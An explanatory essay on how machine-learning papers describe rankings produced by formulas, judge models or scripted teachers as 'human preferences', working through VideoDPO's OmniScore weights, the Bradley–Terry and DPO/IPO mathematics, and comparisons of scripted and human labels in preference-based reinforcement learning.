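# When Machine-Learning Papers Call an Engineered Score a Human Preference

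## What do "preference" and "handcrafted metric" mean in machine learning?

In machine learning, preference data are records of comparisons. Each record contains a prompt, two outputs that a model produced for it, and a label showing which output was chosen. Developers use these records to train chatbots, image generators and video generators, usually with the stated aim of aligning the model with human preferences. They often state the same aim even when a formula, a second model or a fixed rule made the comparisons instead of people.

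Two papers on text-to-video models, posted about a month apart, show the range of meanings. For *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) hired professional annotators. The researchers used twelve video generators to make 108,000 videos from 16,000 prompts, then arranged them into 182,000 triplets of one prompt and two videos. For each triplet, the annotators picked the better video or recorded a tie, separately for visual quality, motion quality and fit to the prompt. Three annotators judged each sample, and another reviewer settled disagreements.

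Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *VideoDPO*, also aimed to align video generators with "user preferences", but without asking anyone to compare videos. They generated four videos for each of 10,000 prompts and rated each video with a score called OmniScore, which covers image quality, flicker, the steadiness of the subject from frame to frame and fit to the prompt, among other things. They then labelled the highest-scoring video for each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. Human labelling is expensive, and the researchers present "eliminating the reliance on human annotation" as a strength of the method.

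The difference is easy to miss. Liu, Liu and colleagues compare their data with earlier video preference datasets in a table that includes both the VideoDPO set and two sets they elsewhere call human preference datasets. The table has columns for resolution and clip length but none for who or what chose the preferred video.

### A ranking and a judgement

*Preferences* (2006), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. This definition requires an agent, either a person or a group, who holds X to be better than Y. The entry also describes a purely formal use, in which logicians write A ≻ B for "A is better than B" and study the rules that govern the symbol. They call this "preference logic" even when the ranking matches no individual's wishes.

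"Preference" therefore has two senses, which need separate names. A human preference is a person's judgement that one output is better than another. A preference relation is any ordering of options, whoever or whatever produced it.

Any score s defines a preference relation in which A ranks above B exactly when s(A) is greater than s(B). Because numbers are ordered, this relation is complete (any two options can be compared) and transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C). People's preferences can fail to be transitive. The encyclopedia's example is a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker is indifferent between each adjacent pair but still prefers the first cup to the thousandth. A formula that counted grains would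 rank all thousand cups without a tie. This makes the formula convenient to train on, but the strict order comes from the numbers and is not evidence about drinkers' preferences.

A handcrafted metric is a scoring rule whose designers chose its components and their weights. If it adds or averages several measurements with fixed weights, it is a composite score. A metric is still handcrafted if some of its components are neural networks. OmniScore, for instance, uses a vision-language model to rate how well a video fits its prompt. If such a component was trained on people's ratings, the metric reflects some human taste, but those ratings were of other material, and the designers still decide how much the component counts.

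OmniScore's ranking of video A above video B follows from how the score is defined. The claim that people prefer video A is a prediction, which may well be right but needs checking against people's answers. A paper conflates the two when it infers the preference from the ranking without that check, and the conflation is hard to notice because the word "preferred" fits both.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give an especially clear example of a preference relation that involves no person. Their theory allows the value of an answer to be human preference or "simply some arbitrary function we wish to optimize", and in one experiment they used the number of bold section headings. They trained a small Llama language model on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat an answer with two. The model averaged 5.9 headings per answer before training and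 81.1 afterwards, when nearly every word had become a heading. Training on the reversed pairs instead lowered the average to 1.1. Geng and colleagues don't claim that anyone likes headings, so this isn't a flaw in the experiment, but it shows that preference training can succeed completely, by its own measure, on a ranking no reader would endorse.

### What a choice reveals

Economists had a related argument decades earlier. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to states of mind. According to *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, the revealed preference theory that followed treats choice as the basic notion and a preference ordering as only a formal representation of it. Sen (1973) objected in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*. Nathan Lambert, who works on training language models at the Allen Institute for AI, summarizes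 the objection in a course slide (*Lecture 8*) as saying that choice is not the same as preference and that the theory is too thin. Sen's stock example is a dinner guest who would enjoy an apple but leaves the last one in the bowl out of politeness. An observer who infers preferences from choices will conclude that the guest does not like apples.

Sen's point also applies to careless claims about annotators. An annotator's click is a choice made for pay and under written instructions. Liu, Liu and colleagues, for example, trained their annotators on guidelines that spell out what counts as visual quality, including clarity and richness of detail. The click is evidence of what the person values, but sometimes poor evidence. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on survey research in which people routinely answer questions they have no opinion on.

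Even the strictest revealed-preference theorist, though, needs somebody who chooses. Under OmniScore, the winner is the video with the highest score, and no person chooses it. The nearest human choices are the designers' decisions about what to measure. On a generous reading, these reveal what a few researchers think makes a good video, which is worth knowing but is different from what users prefer.

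### From comparisons to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to raise a number called the reward. Someone has to supply that number. This is simple for a board game, because the rules define a win, but nobody knows how to write a formula for a clear explanation or a kind tone.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way around this. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the usual procedure for language models. Crowdworkers compare pairs of texts, and a second network, the reward model, learns from their choices to rate any text. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the language model to write text that the reward model rates highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

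To get from choices to ratings, the reward model relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is 0.73, so the formula predicts that A will win 73 comparisons in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction, because only the gap matters. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable. The penalty for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which here is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. Over many annotators, the total penalty is smallest when the predicted split matches the actual one, so training moves the gap towards 1 for a 73 to 27 vote and towards 0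 for an even vote.

When a formula supplies the choices, A beats B every time, whether its score is far higher or higher only in the third decimal place. The best-fitting gap for that pair therefore has no upper limit, and in practice it stops growing only because training stops or other pairs constrain it. The fitted model still produces what looks like a probability, but it no longer estimates the share of people who would choose A.

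Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. Take the RLHF goal of earning reward while staying close to the starting model, and let β be the strength of the penalty for straying. The ideal model for that goal has a known form: it multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Turned around, the equation expresses the reward through probabilities:

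r(A) = β · log(p_new(A) / p_start(A)) + a term that is the same for every output to that prompt.

When the Bradley–Terry formula is applied to two outputs for the same prompt, the term they share cancels. DPO substitutes the remaining expression for r and trains the model directly on the pairs. If β is 0.5 and the model has doubled its probability for A and halved its probability for B, the implied chance that A wins is two in three. Each further training pair with A marked as chosen raises that chance.

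None of these formulas has a term for who made the choice. The same code processes annotators' verdicts and a heading-counter's verdicts, and the original DPO notation does not distinguish them. A paper can easily mark the difference with separate symbols. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses Z for a label from a person and Ẑ for a label from a language model acting as judge. It gives each kind of label its own probability function and warns that the second may not align with human preferences.

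### Who or what picked the winner

Sources of a ranking can be roughly ordered by how far removed the label is from a person who looked at the two outputs.

1. People compare the outputs directly. Liu, Liu and colleagues also had their annotators give each video a mark from 1 to 5, and found that annotators could still tell apart videos to which they had given the same mark.
2. A reward model learns from such comparisons and predicts the winner for new outputs. Lambert and colleagues put the agreement between people and reward models, in work up to 2023, at roughly 60 to 75 percent. Guessing would score 50.
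3. A judge model, meaning a language model with a prompt that asks it to score or compare outputs, picks the winner. For Tülu 3, an open language model of 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o did this job, at a cost that Geng and colleagues estimate at about $10,000.
4. A rubric grader, which is a judge model with a written list of weighted criteria, checks each output against the list.
5. A formula or a simulator computes a score. OmniScore belongs here, and so do the tests that check whether a program runs correctly. So do scripted teachers, programs that answer comparison questions in place of a person by consulting a known reward.
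6. A rule of thumb settles the matter before anyone or anything inspects the outputs, for example "the larger model's answer wins".

The order of the middle items is debatable. A rubric written by an experienced doctor may contain more human judgement than a prompt that simply tells a judge model to pick the better reply. The rubric is still listed further from human preference because its author chose the criteria in advance and may never see the two outputs being ranked.

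Some preference datasets pick the winning answer by the size of the model that wrote it. Geng and colleagues used answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model as the winners and answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter version as the losers. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs matched the performance of Tülu 3 across eleven benchmarks, without GPT-4o or any other strong model. *Olmo 3* (2025) took up the idea for an open reasoning model, pairing answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with answers from one of 0.6 billion, over 200,000 prompts. Although the result is still called a preference dataset, *Olmo 3* treats preference tuning as "contrastive learning" that raises capability, and notes that earlier work had treated it mainly as a way to improve alignment with human values and preferences.

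*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) partially checks how often the larger model's answer is really better, using known correct answers. On tasks where a model had to search for information, the size rule agreed with the correct answers on 84.5 to 89.1 percent of the pairs that could be checked, and on reasoning tasks it agreed on about 66 percent. Only 17.6 to 23.6 percent of pairs could be checked, because in most of the others both answers were wrong, so the accuracy of the labels as a whole is unknown. The check also measured correctness, so its results would be little evidence of what readers like even if they covered every pair.

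A label isn't necessarily worse because it involves less human judgment. In his lecture, Lambert says developers use preferences "when there is no right answer". When there is one, a program that checks it will usually work better than asking people to vote. He gives the example of a prompt that asks for a description of the ocean in lower case, where a few lines of code can tell which answer complied. But such a check is evidence only of correctness, and a claim about human preference needs human judgments at some stage of the labeling process.

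A single training run often combines scores from several sources. In the reinforcement-learning stage of *Olmo 3*, a rule-based program compares mathematical answers with a reference, test cases score code, and a judge model gives open-ended chat replies a score between 0 and 1. The training algorithm receives all of these as one quantity, the reward.

### How costs, rewards and preferences merged

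Lambert, Gilbert and Zick argue that the vocabulary is loose because RLHF combined three notions of "better" that different disciplines had developed for different purposes.

The concept of a cost comes from control engineering. An engineer might minimize a physical quantity, such as the energy a machine uses to complete a movement, and can say what the optimum would be. In 1957 Richard Bellman published an equation for finding the best course of action step by step in an environment with fixed rules, and modern reinforcement learning still depends on it. The concept of a reward comes from Edward Thorndike and B. F. Skinner's work on the psychology of animal learning, where a reward graded how good an action was. Engineers borrowed the word "reinforcement" in the 1960s, and algorithms in later decades combined the psychologists' vocabulary with Bellman's mathematics.

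Preferences have a longer and more philosophical history. Lambert and colleagues trace it to the *Port-Royal Logic*, a French textbook from 1662 that advised readers to weigh a good or an evil together with its probability. Jeremy Bentham's hedonic calculus put all of life on one scale, and Frank Ramsey showed how to quantify preference and belief together. In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem showing that if a person's preferences satisfy a few axioms, including completeness and transitivity, a single utility function can represent them, and choosing rationally means maximizing its expected value.

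RLHF relies on that theorem because it appears to justify replacing preferences with a number, which can then serve as a reward. Lambert argues that RLHF meets essentially none of the theorem's conditions. Preferences shift while people are labelling, depend on how the interface presents the options, and can be circular. Combining many people's preferences is also difficult, since Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can do it while meeting a few basic standards of fairness. Lambert seems right that a reward model can't represent preferences exactly, but too harsh about its usefulness, since a model that predicts 70 percent of people's choices has captured something about them. Lambert and colleagues use the name "reward model" because the model serves as a target for optimization, and they decline to call it an accurate representation of human values.

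Their paper is an intellectual history based on selected works, so it is better evidence of where the words came from than of how often they have misled anyone. Still, that history makes the use of "preference" in *VideoDPO* look odd. RLHF replaced the reward formula with human comparisons because nobody could write the formula down. Liu, Wu and colleagues did write one down, ranked videos by it, and passed the ranking to a method built for human comparisons, so the formula's rankings came to be called preferences.

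## When did formulas begin to stand in for people?

VideoDPO was a late example of this practice. Researchers in a field called preference-based reinforcement learning had used formulas to answer comparison questions since at least 2012. In this field, a program called an agent steers a simulated robot or plays a video game, a teacher compares short clips of its behaviour, and the agent learns to do more of what the teacher picks. The teacher is in principle a person, but in much of the research it has been a few lines of code, and for years researchers were quite open about that.

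### People and an oracle on the same tasks

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used preferences from both people and a program on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then watched pairs of one- to two-second clips. They picked the better clip, declared a tie or said they couldn't compare the two, usually within five seconds. In parallel runs, a program that the researchers called a synthetic oracle picked the clip with the higher reward from the simulator.

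The method was meant for goals without a formula, such as scrambling an egg, where success can only be measured by asking someone. To test it without asking anyone, the researchers chose tasks whose reward they knew, hid the reward from the agent, and counted how much the agent earned. They said a reward function "generates" a set of preferences if the teacher always prefers the clip with the higher total reward. This is true of the oracle by construction but is only an assumption about people. To make the assumption more plausible, the researchers removed the penalty for large torques (twisting forces at the joints) from the robot tasks, because nobody can see a torque in a video.

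On the robot tasks, the contractors' answers ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient, except with a four-legged robot called Ant, where they did better than the oracle's. This was apparently because the instructions asked for clips in which Ant was "standing upright", a useful hint. On most of the Atari games, people did about as well as the oracle or slightly worse. In Q\*bert, agents trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, people gave credit for any progress towards passing another car, and their agent beat one trained on the game's own score.

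These comparisons are rough. Each human result comes from a single run, while the oracle's results are averages of three or five, and on two robot tasks the "human" was one of the researchers because time was short. All the agents were scored on the simulator's reward, so human feedback could do better than the oracle only where it happened to help the agent earn that reward. Oddly, agents trained on 1,400 of the oracle's answers slightly outscored agents trained on the true reward, which worried a reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was a better guide because it also credited behaviour that usually leads to high reward.

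The experiment closest to the method's purpose used no formula. The researchers made 900 comparisons themselves, in under an hour, and used them to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips. But when they tested which parts of the algorithm mattered, they used only synthetic labels.

### Why code took over

The need for new answers in every run was a bigger obstacle to using people than wages. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, against about $25 for the computing. But the agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so each run needs people to compare new clips. Testing one change to the algorithm on eight robot tasks, with five runs of 700 comparisons each, would take 28,000 comparisons, or 23 to 39 hours at the contractors' pace. A program can make the comparisons at once, and another laboratory can get the same answers from it a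 year later. The right answer is also known, so researchers can measure how well the agent learned the intended task.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, turned the idea into a standard test with two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. They called real human input ideal but "prohibitive" for comparing algorithms quickly. Their starting point was the oracle's rule, which later work calls a scripted teacher. For clips of H time steps with reward r at each step, it is:

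prefer A if r(A, 1) + … + r(A, H) > r(B, 1) + … + r(B, H), and otherwise prefer B.

Lee and colleagues thought this teacher too perfect to pass for a person, so they added five departures from the rule, which they tested one at a time:

- Noise makes the choice random, with probability σ(β × (total of A − total of B)) for A. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a "rationality constant" β. At β = 0 the teacher tosses a coin, and as β grows it approaches the perfect rule.
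- Short-sightedness multiplies the reward at step t by γ^(H − t), so that later moments count for more. Suppose clip A earns 10 points in the first of three steps and nothing afterwards, while clip B earns 9 in the last step. The perfect teacher picks A. With γ at 0.9, A's total shrinks to 8.1 and B wins.
- The teacher skips the question if neither clip reaches a minimum total.
- It declares a tie if the totals are close enough.
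- It makes a mistake, giving the opposite answer, 10 percent of the time.

Two leading algorithms handled skipped questions and ties fairly well but often performed poorly with noise and mistakes. This finding was useful, and no experiment with people could have isolated the causes as neatly.

Still, all five departures leave the teacher's goal unchanged. They alter how closely its answers follow the formula, or which moments count towards them. A person who thinks a slower, steadier gait is better could be represented only as a source of errors. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) partly addresses this by giving each scripted user different weights on three features of a robot's behaviour, so that the users differ in taste, though the designers chose the features. It then applies B-Pref's noise, altering 16 or 28 percent of the labels to make them resemble real people's.

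Adding up rewards is a doubtful model of how people judge. Suppose a robot in a maze loses a point for every step until it finds the exit. Two equally long clips, one of it walking towards the exit and one of it walking away, have the same total, so the rule scores them equally, while most people would prefer the first. An alternative rule compares regret, meaning how far the behaviour in each clip falls short of the best available. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reversed B-Pref's approach and trained people to answer as a formula would. People trained in the regret rule gave labels that led to near-optimal behaviour more often than a control group's labels did. Training in the summed-reward rule gave comparatively poor results.

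### Where people and scripts part ways

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, tested whether results obtained with a scripted teacher also hold when people provide the labels. Their new reward model considers what happened earlier in a clip and gives some moments more weight than others because, they argue, people judge in context and react strongly to striking events. They compared it with two baselines that weight all moments equally, only one of which has memory of earlier moments. They trained all three models on people's labels and on a script's labels. For reference, they also trained agents directly on the task reward.

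| Tasks | Labels from | Baseline without memory | Baseline with memory | New method | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | People | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 | 58.79 |
| AntMaze | Script | 26.31 | 38.97 | 50.00 | 58.79 |
| Locomotion | People | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 | 84.37 |
| Locomotion | Script | 79.60 | 85.56 | 80.10 | 84.37 |
| Robot arm | People | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.68 | 78.56 |
| Robot arm | Script | 77.31 | 73.37 | 77.63 | 78.56 |

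On the first two sets of tasks, random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The robot-arm figures are success rates in percent.

In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. The new method did about equally well with either teacher, while both baselines did worse with people than with the script. Its lead over the better baseline was 11 points with the script and 25 with people. On the locomotion tasks, the baseline with memory came first with the script, and the new method came first with people. But that reversal depends on one of the four datasets, the one for a hopping robot, where scores had a standard deviation of around 30 points or more between runs. Without that dataset, the new method leads with both teachers.

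Kim and colleagues also checked how often the script and the people picked the same clip, and found that disagreement was "quite high" on every task. In one pair, the script chose the clip in which the ant robot was closer to the goal but had flipped over, while the person chose the other clip. They warned that tests with scripted teachers "can generate misleading information" and asked for a new benchmark.

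The "real human" teachers in this experiment were the authors themselves, who wanted experts because crowd workers' labels can be noisy. They answered between 100 and 1,000 questions per dataset. Their written instructions were to rank a robot lower if it had fallen or was heading the wrong way, even if it was closer to the goal. Some of the disagreement therefore arose because the people and the script used different criteria. The warning still holds, because people can notice what a reward formula leaves out, which is a good reason to ask them. But the experiment provides little evidence of how far an ordinary user would differ from the script.

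The AntMaze scores are also affected by a simulator bug, which An, Zuo and colleagues (2023) reported in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*. In the recorded training data, the goal moves between attempts, but in the test maze it stays in one place. When they made the goal move, the score of the learning algorithm that Kim and colleagues had used fell from 62.0 to 1.5 on one maze, even though the algorithm had access to the true reward. The gap between the teachers may well remain, since every method was tested with the same bug, but the scores are not a good measure of navigation.

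An and colleagues also compared scripted and human labels, on other tasks. They took some of the human labels from the *Preference Transformer* dataset and provided the rest themselves. One of the three methods they tested did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones, whereas the baselines in *Preference Transformer* had mostly done better with scripted labels. Scripted labels therefore don't consistently raise or lower an algorithm's results, so no simple correction would work. An and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of label "should not be treated interchangeably".

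### A test with two thousand people

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple (2024) reported a much larger comparison. They recruited 2,033 people from 46 countries to judge clips of a simulated two-legged robot learning to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label. In the first round, when the crowd and the script labelled the same clips, their labels matched on 71 percent of pairs for standing, 75 percent for walking and 58 percent for running. Part of the disagreement comes from ties, which were common in the crowd's labels and absent from the script's.

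Agreement was a poor guide to training results. After that first round, the crowd's labels produced better agents on all three tasks, including running, where agreement was lowest. After the last of ten rounds, the script's labels produced better agents. On a scale where 1 matches an agent trained on the task's own reward, the scores with the script's and the crowd's labels were 0.96 and 0.61 for standing, 0.91 and 0.80 for walking, and 0.60 and 0.53 for running.

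Metcalf and colleagues think people struggle to rank clips once all of them are close to the target. The agent that people had taught to walk was running, with both feet off the ground, which supports this explanation. But the participants agreed with one another more in the late rounds than in the early ones, which may mean they shared a standard that the formula doesn't include. The experiment can't settle which explanation is right, because the researchers graded the agents with the same formula they used to generate the scripted labels.

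Their practical conclusion seems right. Scripted labels are good enough for developing algorithms and testing their parts, and findings will probably carry over to people until late in training, when they may not.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result: an average score of 78.6 with a scripted teacher and 75.5 with people, over seven datasets. The two scores differed by less than four points on five of the datasets, but on one walking dataset the score fell from 108.1 with the scripted teacher to 90.8 with people. Four people without a robotics background labelled the robot-arm tasks. The locomotion labels were made by Kim and colleagues in 2023, so the same few researchers' judgements still represent human preference three years later. The comparison covers only one method, so it can't show whether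 people's labels would change which method scores best.

### How "synthetic" dropped out of the name

Scripted teachers had faults, but the papers that used them seldom misled a careful reader about whether a person or a program had made the choices. Researchers called these teachers synthetic, simulated or scripted, and often printed results from human teachers in the next column. An and colleagues gave their scripted teachers a separate section, which they described as less realistic and included "for reference purposes". The custom continues in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), which calls its labels synthetic and restricts them to controlled experiments.

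This openness mattered because it let readers know what kind of claim to expect. In a test, a scripted teacher stands in for a person. The researchers know the reward, hide it from the algorithm, and see whether the algorithm can recover it from comparisons. Success is evidence that the algorithm learns the reward its teacher uses, but gives no reason to think that the reward matches anyone's taste.

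DPO made it easier to overlook that a formula had replaced a person. In the older experiments, the agent usually kept asking questions while it learned, so the researchers had to describe what answered them. DPO can start from a finished file of pairs, which makes that description easier to leave out. The formula's role also changed. The older experiments used it as a hidden answer key for testing an algorithm, but VideoDPO trains a model to score higher on it. Nothing in that procedure imitates a person, yet papers kept the word "preference" and often dropped "synthetic".

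The wording was also loosening in robotics, so DPO can't be the whole explanation. In *PrefCLM*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) object that scripted teachers depend on predefined rewards and are "not intended for real-world applications". In their own system, several language models each write a scoring function in code, and a fixed procedure combines the scores to pick the better clip. Wang and colleagues call the result synthetic in places, and they tested with ten people a version that takes users' comments into account. But they also call the language models' combined rankings "crowdsourced" preferences.

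## How does a score become a preference pair?

Turning a scoring formula into a preference dataset takes very little code. VideoDPO is a useful example because Liu and colleagues published the formula and its weights, so a reader can work out why a particular video would win.

### From four videos to one label

People wrote the prompts, which Liu and colleagues took from a public collection. The generator they wanted to improve made four videos for each prompt, and software then measured each video in seven ways.

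| Measurement | What the software does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | Compares image features from frame to frame | 4 |
| Temporal flickering | Averages the differences between frames that should look still | 4 |
| Motion smoothness | Compares the movement with what a model for filling in missing frames would expect | 4 |
| Dynamic degree | Estimates how much the picture moves | 4 |
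| Imaging quality | Predicts a rating for blur, noise and over-exposure | 4 |
| Aesthetic quality | Predicts how beautiful people would find each frame | 4 |
| Match to the text | Compares features of the video with features of the prompt | 1 |

The raw measurements have different ranges, so Liu and colleagues stretched four of them to run from 0 to 1:

rescaled value = (raw value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

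For motion smoothness the minimum is 0.706 and the maximum is 0.9975, so a raw value of 0.95 becomes 0.84. The limits and the measurements come from *VBench*, a test suite for video generators by Huang, He and colleagues (2023). They estimated the upper limits from real videos and most of the lower ones from random noise or from frames joined together to look bad.

OmniScore is then a weighted sum:

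OmniScore = 4 × (sum of the six visual values) + 1 × (text value).

The highest possible total is 25. For each prompt, the videos with the highest and lowest totals form the pair, and the other two are not used. This rule produces a winner and a loser even when all four videos are dreadful or all four are excellent.

The last step is to train the video generator with DPO. The generator is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in stages, and its probability of producing a given video is hard to compute. Liu and colleagues therefore used a version of DPO made for image generators, which replaces that probability with the model's error in predicting the noise added to a video. Training lowers this error on the preferred video relative to the rejected one. It ran for 3,000 steps with eight pairs in each, so training used each pair between two and three times.

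### How the weights pick the winner

In an invented example, video A follows its prompt closely and has a text value of 0.9, and its six visual values average 0.80. Video B looks slightly better, with a visual average of 0.84, but it shows something quite different from what the user asked for and has a text value of 0.2. With OmniScore's weights, A gets 24 × 0.80 + 0.9 = 20.10 and B gets 24 × 0.84 + 0.2 = 20.36.

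| Weight on text | Total for A | Total for B | "Preferred" video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (OmniScore) | 20.10 | 20.36 | B |
| 4 (same as each visual measurement) | 22.80 | 20.96 | A |
| 6 (a fifth of the total) | 24.60 | 21.36 | A |

The videos are the same in every row. Any weight above about 1.37 makes A the winner, so here the designers' choice of weight determines the "preference". Text counts for only 1/25 of the total, so a perfect match is worth one point more than no match, and a lead of 0.042 in the visual average cancels that.

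Text's weight of 1 may be almost accidental. VBench also favours visual quality by four to one, but it applies the ratio to two averages. *T2V-Turbo-v2* (2024) gives the VBench total as (4 × quality score + semantic score) / 5, where the semantic score averages nine measurements of how well the video fits the prompt. Text therefore gets a fifth of the total, as in the last row of the table. Liu and colleagues write that they built OmniScore by referring to VBench's models "and their corresponding weights", and they give no other reason for the numbers. They seem to have applied the 4 to each visual measurement separately, which cuts text's share from 1/5 to 1/25. The body of their paper also lists background consistency as a visual measurement, but the appendix with the weights omits it. If it belongs in the sum with a weight of 4, text's share is 1/29.

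Rescaling acts as a second, less visible set of weights. Motion smoothness and subject consistency both have a weight of 4, but the range for smoothness is narrow (0.29) and the range for subject consistency is wide (0.85). A raw improvement of 0.01 therefore adds about 0.14 points to OmniScore in smoothness but less than 0.05 in subject consistency.

VBench's own tests with people can't justify the weights, because Huang and colleagues collected human judgements on one measurement at a time. When annotators judged whether a video was in the style of Van Gogh, for example, they were instructed to ignore flicker and everything else. Such judgements can support a particular measurement, but they can't show how much flicker people would accept for a closer match to the prompt. The weights in a composite score set that trade-off, and nobody had asked people about it. Huang and colleagues also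 warned against reducing video quality to one number, because some people care most about flicker and others about fidelity to the text.

A score that gives heavy weight to visual measurements can also stay high when videos have damage any viewer would notice. *DisCa* (2026), a paper on generating videos faster, describes a method that produced completely blurred or collapsed videos when pushed too far, yet VBench's quality score fell by only 6.3 percent. The semantic score usually changed much more in response to this kind of damage, so *DisCa* uses it as the main measure. OmniScore wasn't part of that test, but 24 of OmniScore's 25 points come from six of the seven measurements in VBench's quality score.

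OmniScore does contain some human judgement. Its imaging-quality predictor was trained on rated smartphone photographs, and its aesthetic predictor estimates how beautiful people find a picture. Together they make up 8 of the 25 points. However, the people who gave those ratings judged still images, not videos.

### What a pair leaves out

A pair records which video scored higher, but not by how much. B's lead of 0.26 points in the example produces the same label as a lead of 10 points would, and standard DPO gives both pairs equal weight at the start of training. A single human vote has the same limitation, but the split among several annotators gives some idea of how close the comparison was.

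Liu and colleagues noticed that many of their pairs were nearly level. They tried deleting the closest ones, but this made the results worse: the VBench total after training was 81.93 with all the pairs, 81.42 without the closest quarter and 80.08 without the closest three quarters. They suspect that deleting pairs also removed too many prompts. Their solution was to keep every pair and give more weight to those with unusual scores. They counted how often each OmniScore value occurred across all the videos and multiplied each pair's training penalty by

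(constant / √(frequency of winner's score × frequency of loser's score))^α.

If α is 0, all pairs count equally. If α is 1 and the two scores in one pair are each four times rarer than those in another, the first pair counts four times as much.

Weighting pairs by the rarity of their scores restores some of the lost information, because a pair with one very good video and one very bad one usually has two rare scores. But two videos that both score unusually well also get a large weight, even if their scores are almost equal.

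A method could instead keep the gap and use it as the strength of the preference, but OmniScore's units have no known relation to people's choices. Putting the 0.26-point gap directly into the Bradley–Terry formula would give a prediction that 56 percent of people would choose B. Multiplying all the weights by ten would leave every ranking unchanged but raise the prediction to 93 percent. Dividing the total by 25, to turn the sum into an average, would lower it to just over 50 percent. Only people's answers could show which prediction is closest, so keeping the gap would add information about OmniScore but not about viewers.

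Other researchers can reuse the finished pairs without revisiting the formula. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025) compares its own training data with VideoDPO's "released preference dataset". The same passage names OmniScore, so a careful reader can trace the labels to it, but the phrase alone could equally describe human choices.

### Labels that are always certain

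When a formula supplies the labels, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry gap has no upper limit. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) showed how this affects DPO.

In DPO, β is supposed to control how close the model stays to its starting point. Take two outputs that the starting model produces equally often. The ideal model for DPO's goal then produces the winner with probability

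σ(score gap / β).

If people split 73 to 27, the gap is about 1 and β works as intended. A large β keeps the model near 50 percent, and a small one lets it move almost entirely to the winner. If the winner always wins, the gap is infinite and stays infinite when divided by β, so the ideal model never produces the loser, however large β is.

| β | DPO, people split 73 to 27 | DPO, winner always wins | IPO, winner always wins |
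|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 100% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 73% | 100% | 62% |
| 10 | 52% | 100% | 51% |

The last column shows identity preference optimization (IPO), the remedy that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed. DPO in effect maximizes the logarithm of the odds of winning, which has no upper limit, while IPO maximizes the probability of winning, which can't exceed 1. With two outputs, the winner beats a random draw from the pair three times in four (counting a draw against itself as half a win), and the loser does so one time in four. The gap is therefore 1/2, and the ideal model's probability for the winner is σ(0.5 / β). During training, IPO penalizes the model if the log-ratio between the two outputs increases by more or less than 1/(2β) from its starting value, whereas DPO rewards every further increase.

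Human labels can create the same false certainty when few people judge each pair. If 80 percent of people prefer B but only one person judges the pair, the dataset records a 100 percent preference for whichever video that person picks. Even with three judges, the vote is unanimous 52 percent of the time. Adding more judges would bring the recorded share closer to 80 percent, but running OmniScore a hundred times on the same two videos would give the same winner every time.

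Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that a separately trained reward model, in practice, never reaches the infinite scores that would fit its data perfectly, and that this shortfall happens to keep the final model closer to its starting point. DPO skips the reward model and loses this protection. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, describe the effect on language models trained on labels from a reward model. DPO keeps widening the margin between the two answers instead of stopping at the margin that the reward model's scores imply. They also found a pair in which the reward model had scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, a mistake that can't be detected from the label alone.

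VideoDPO gives unusual pairs extra weight by multiplying their penalty. This affects how fast the model changes, but it doesn't solve the problem, because the penalty still approaches zero only as the margin grows without limit.

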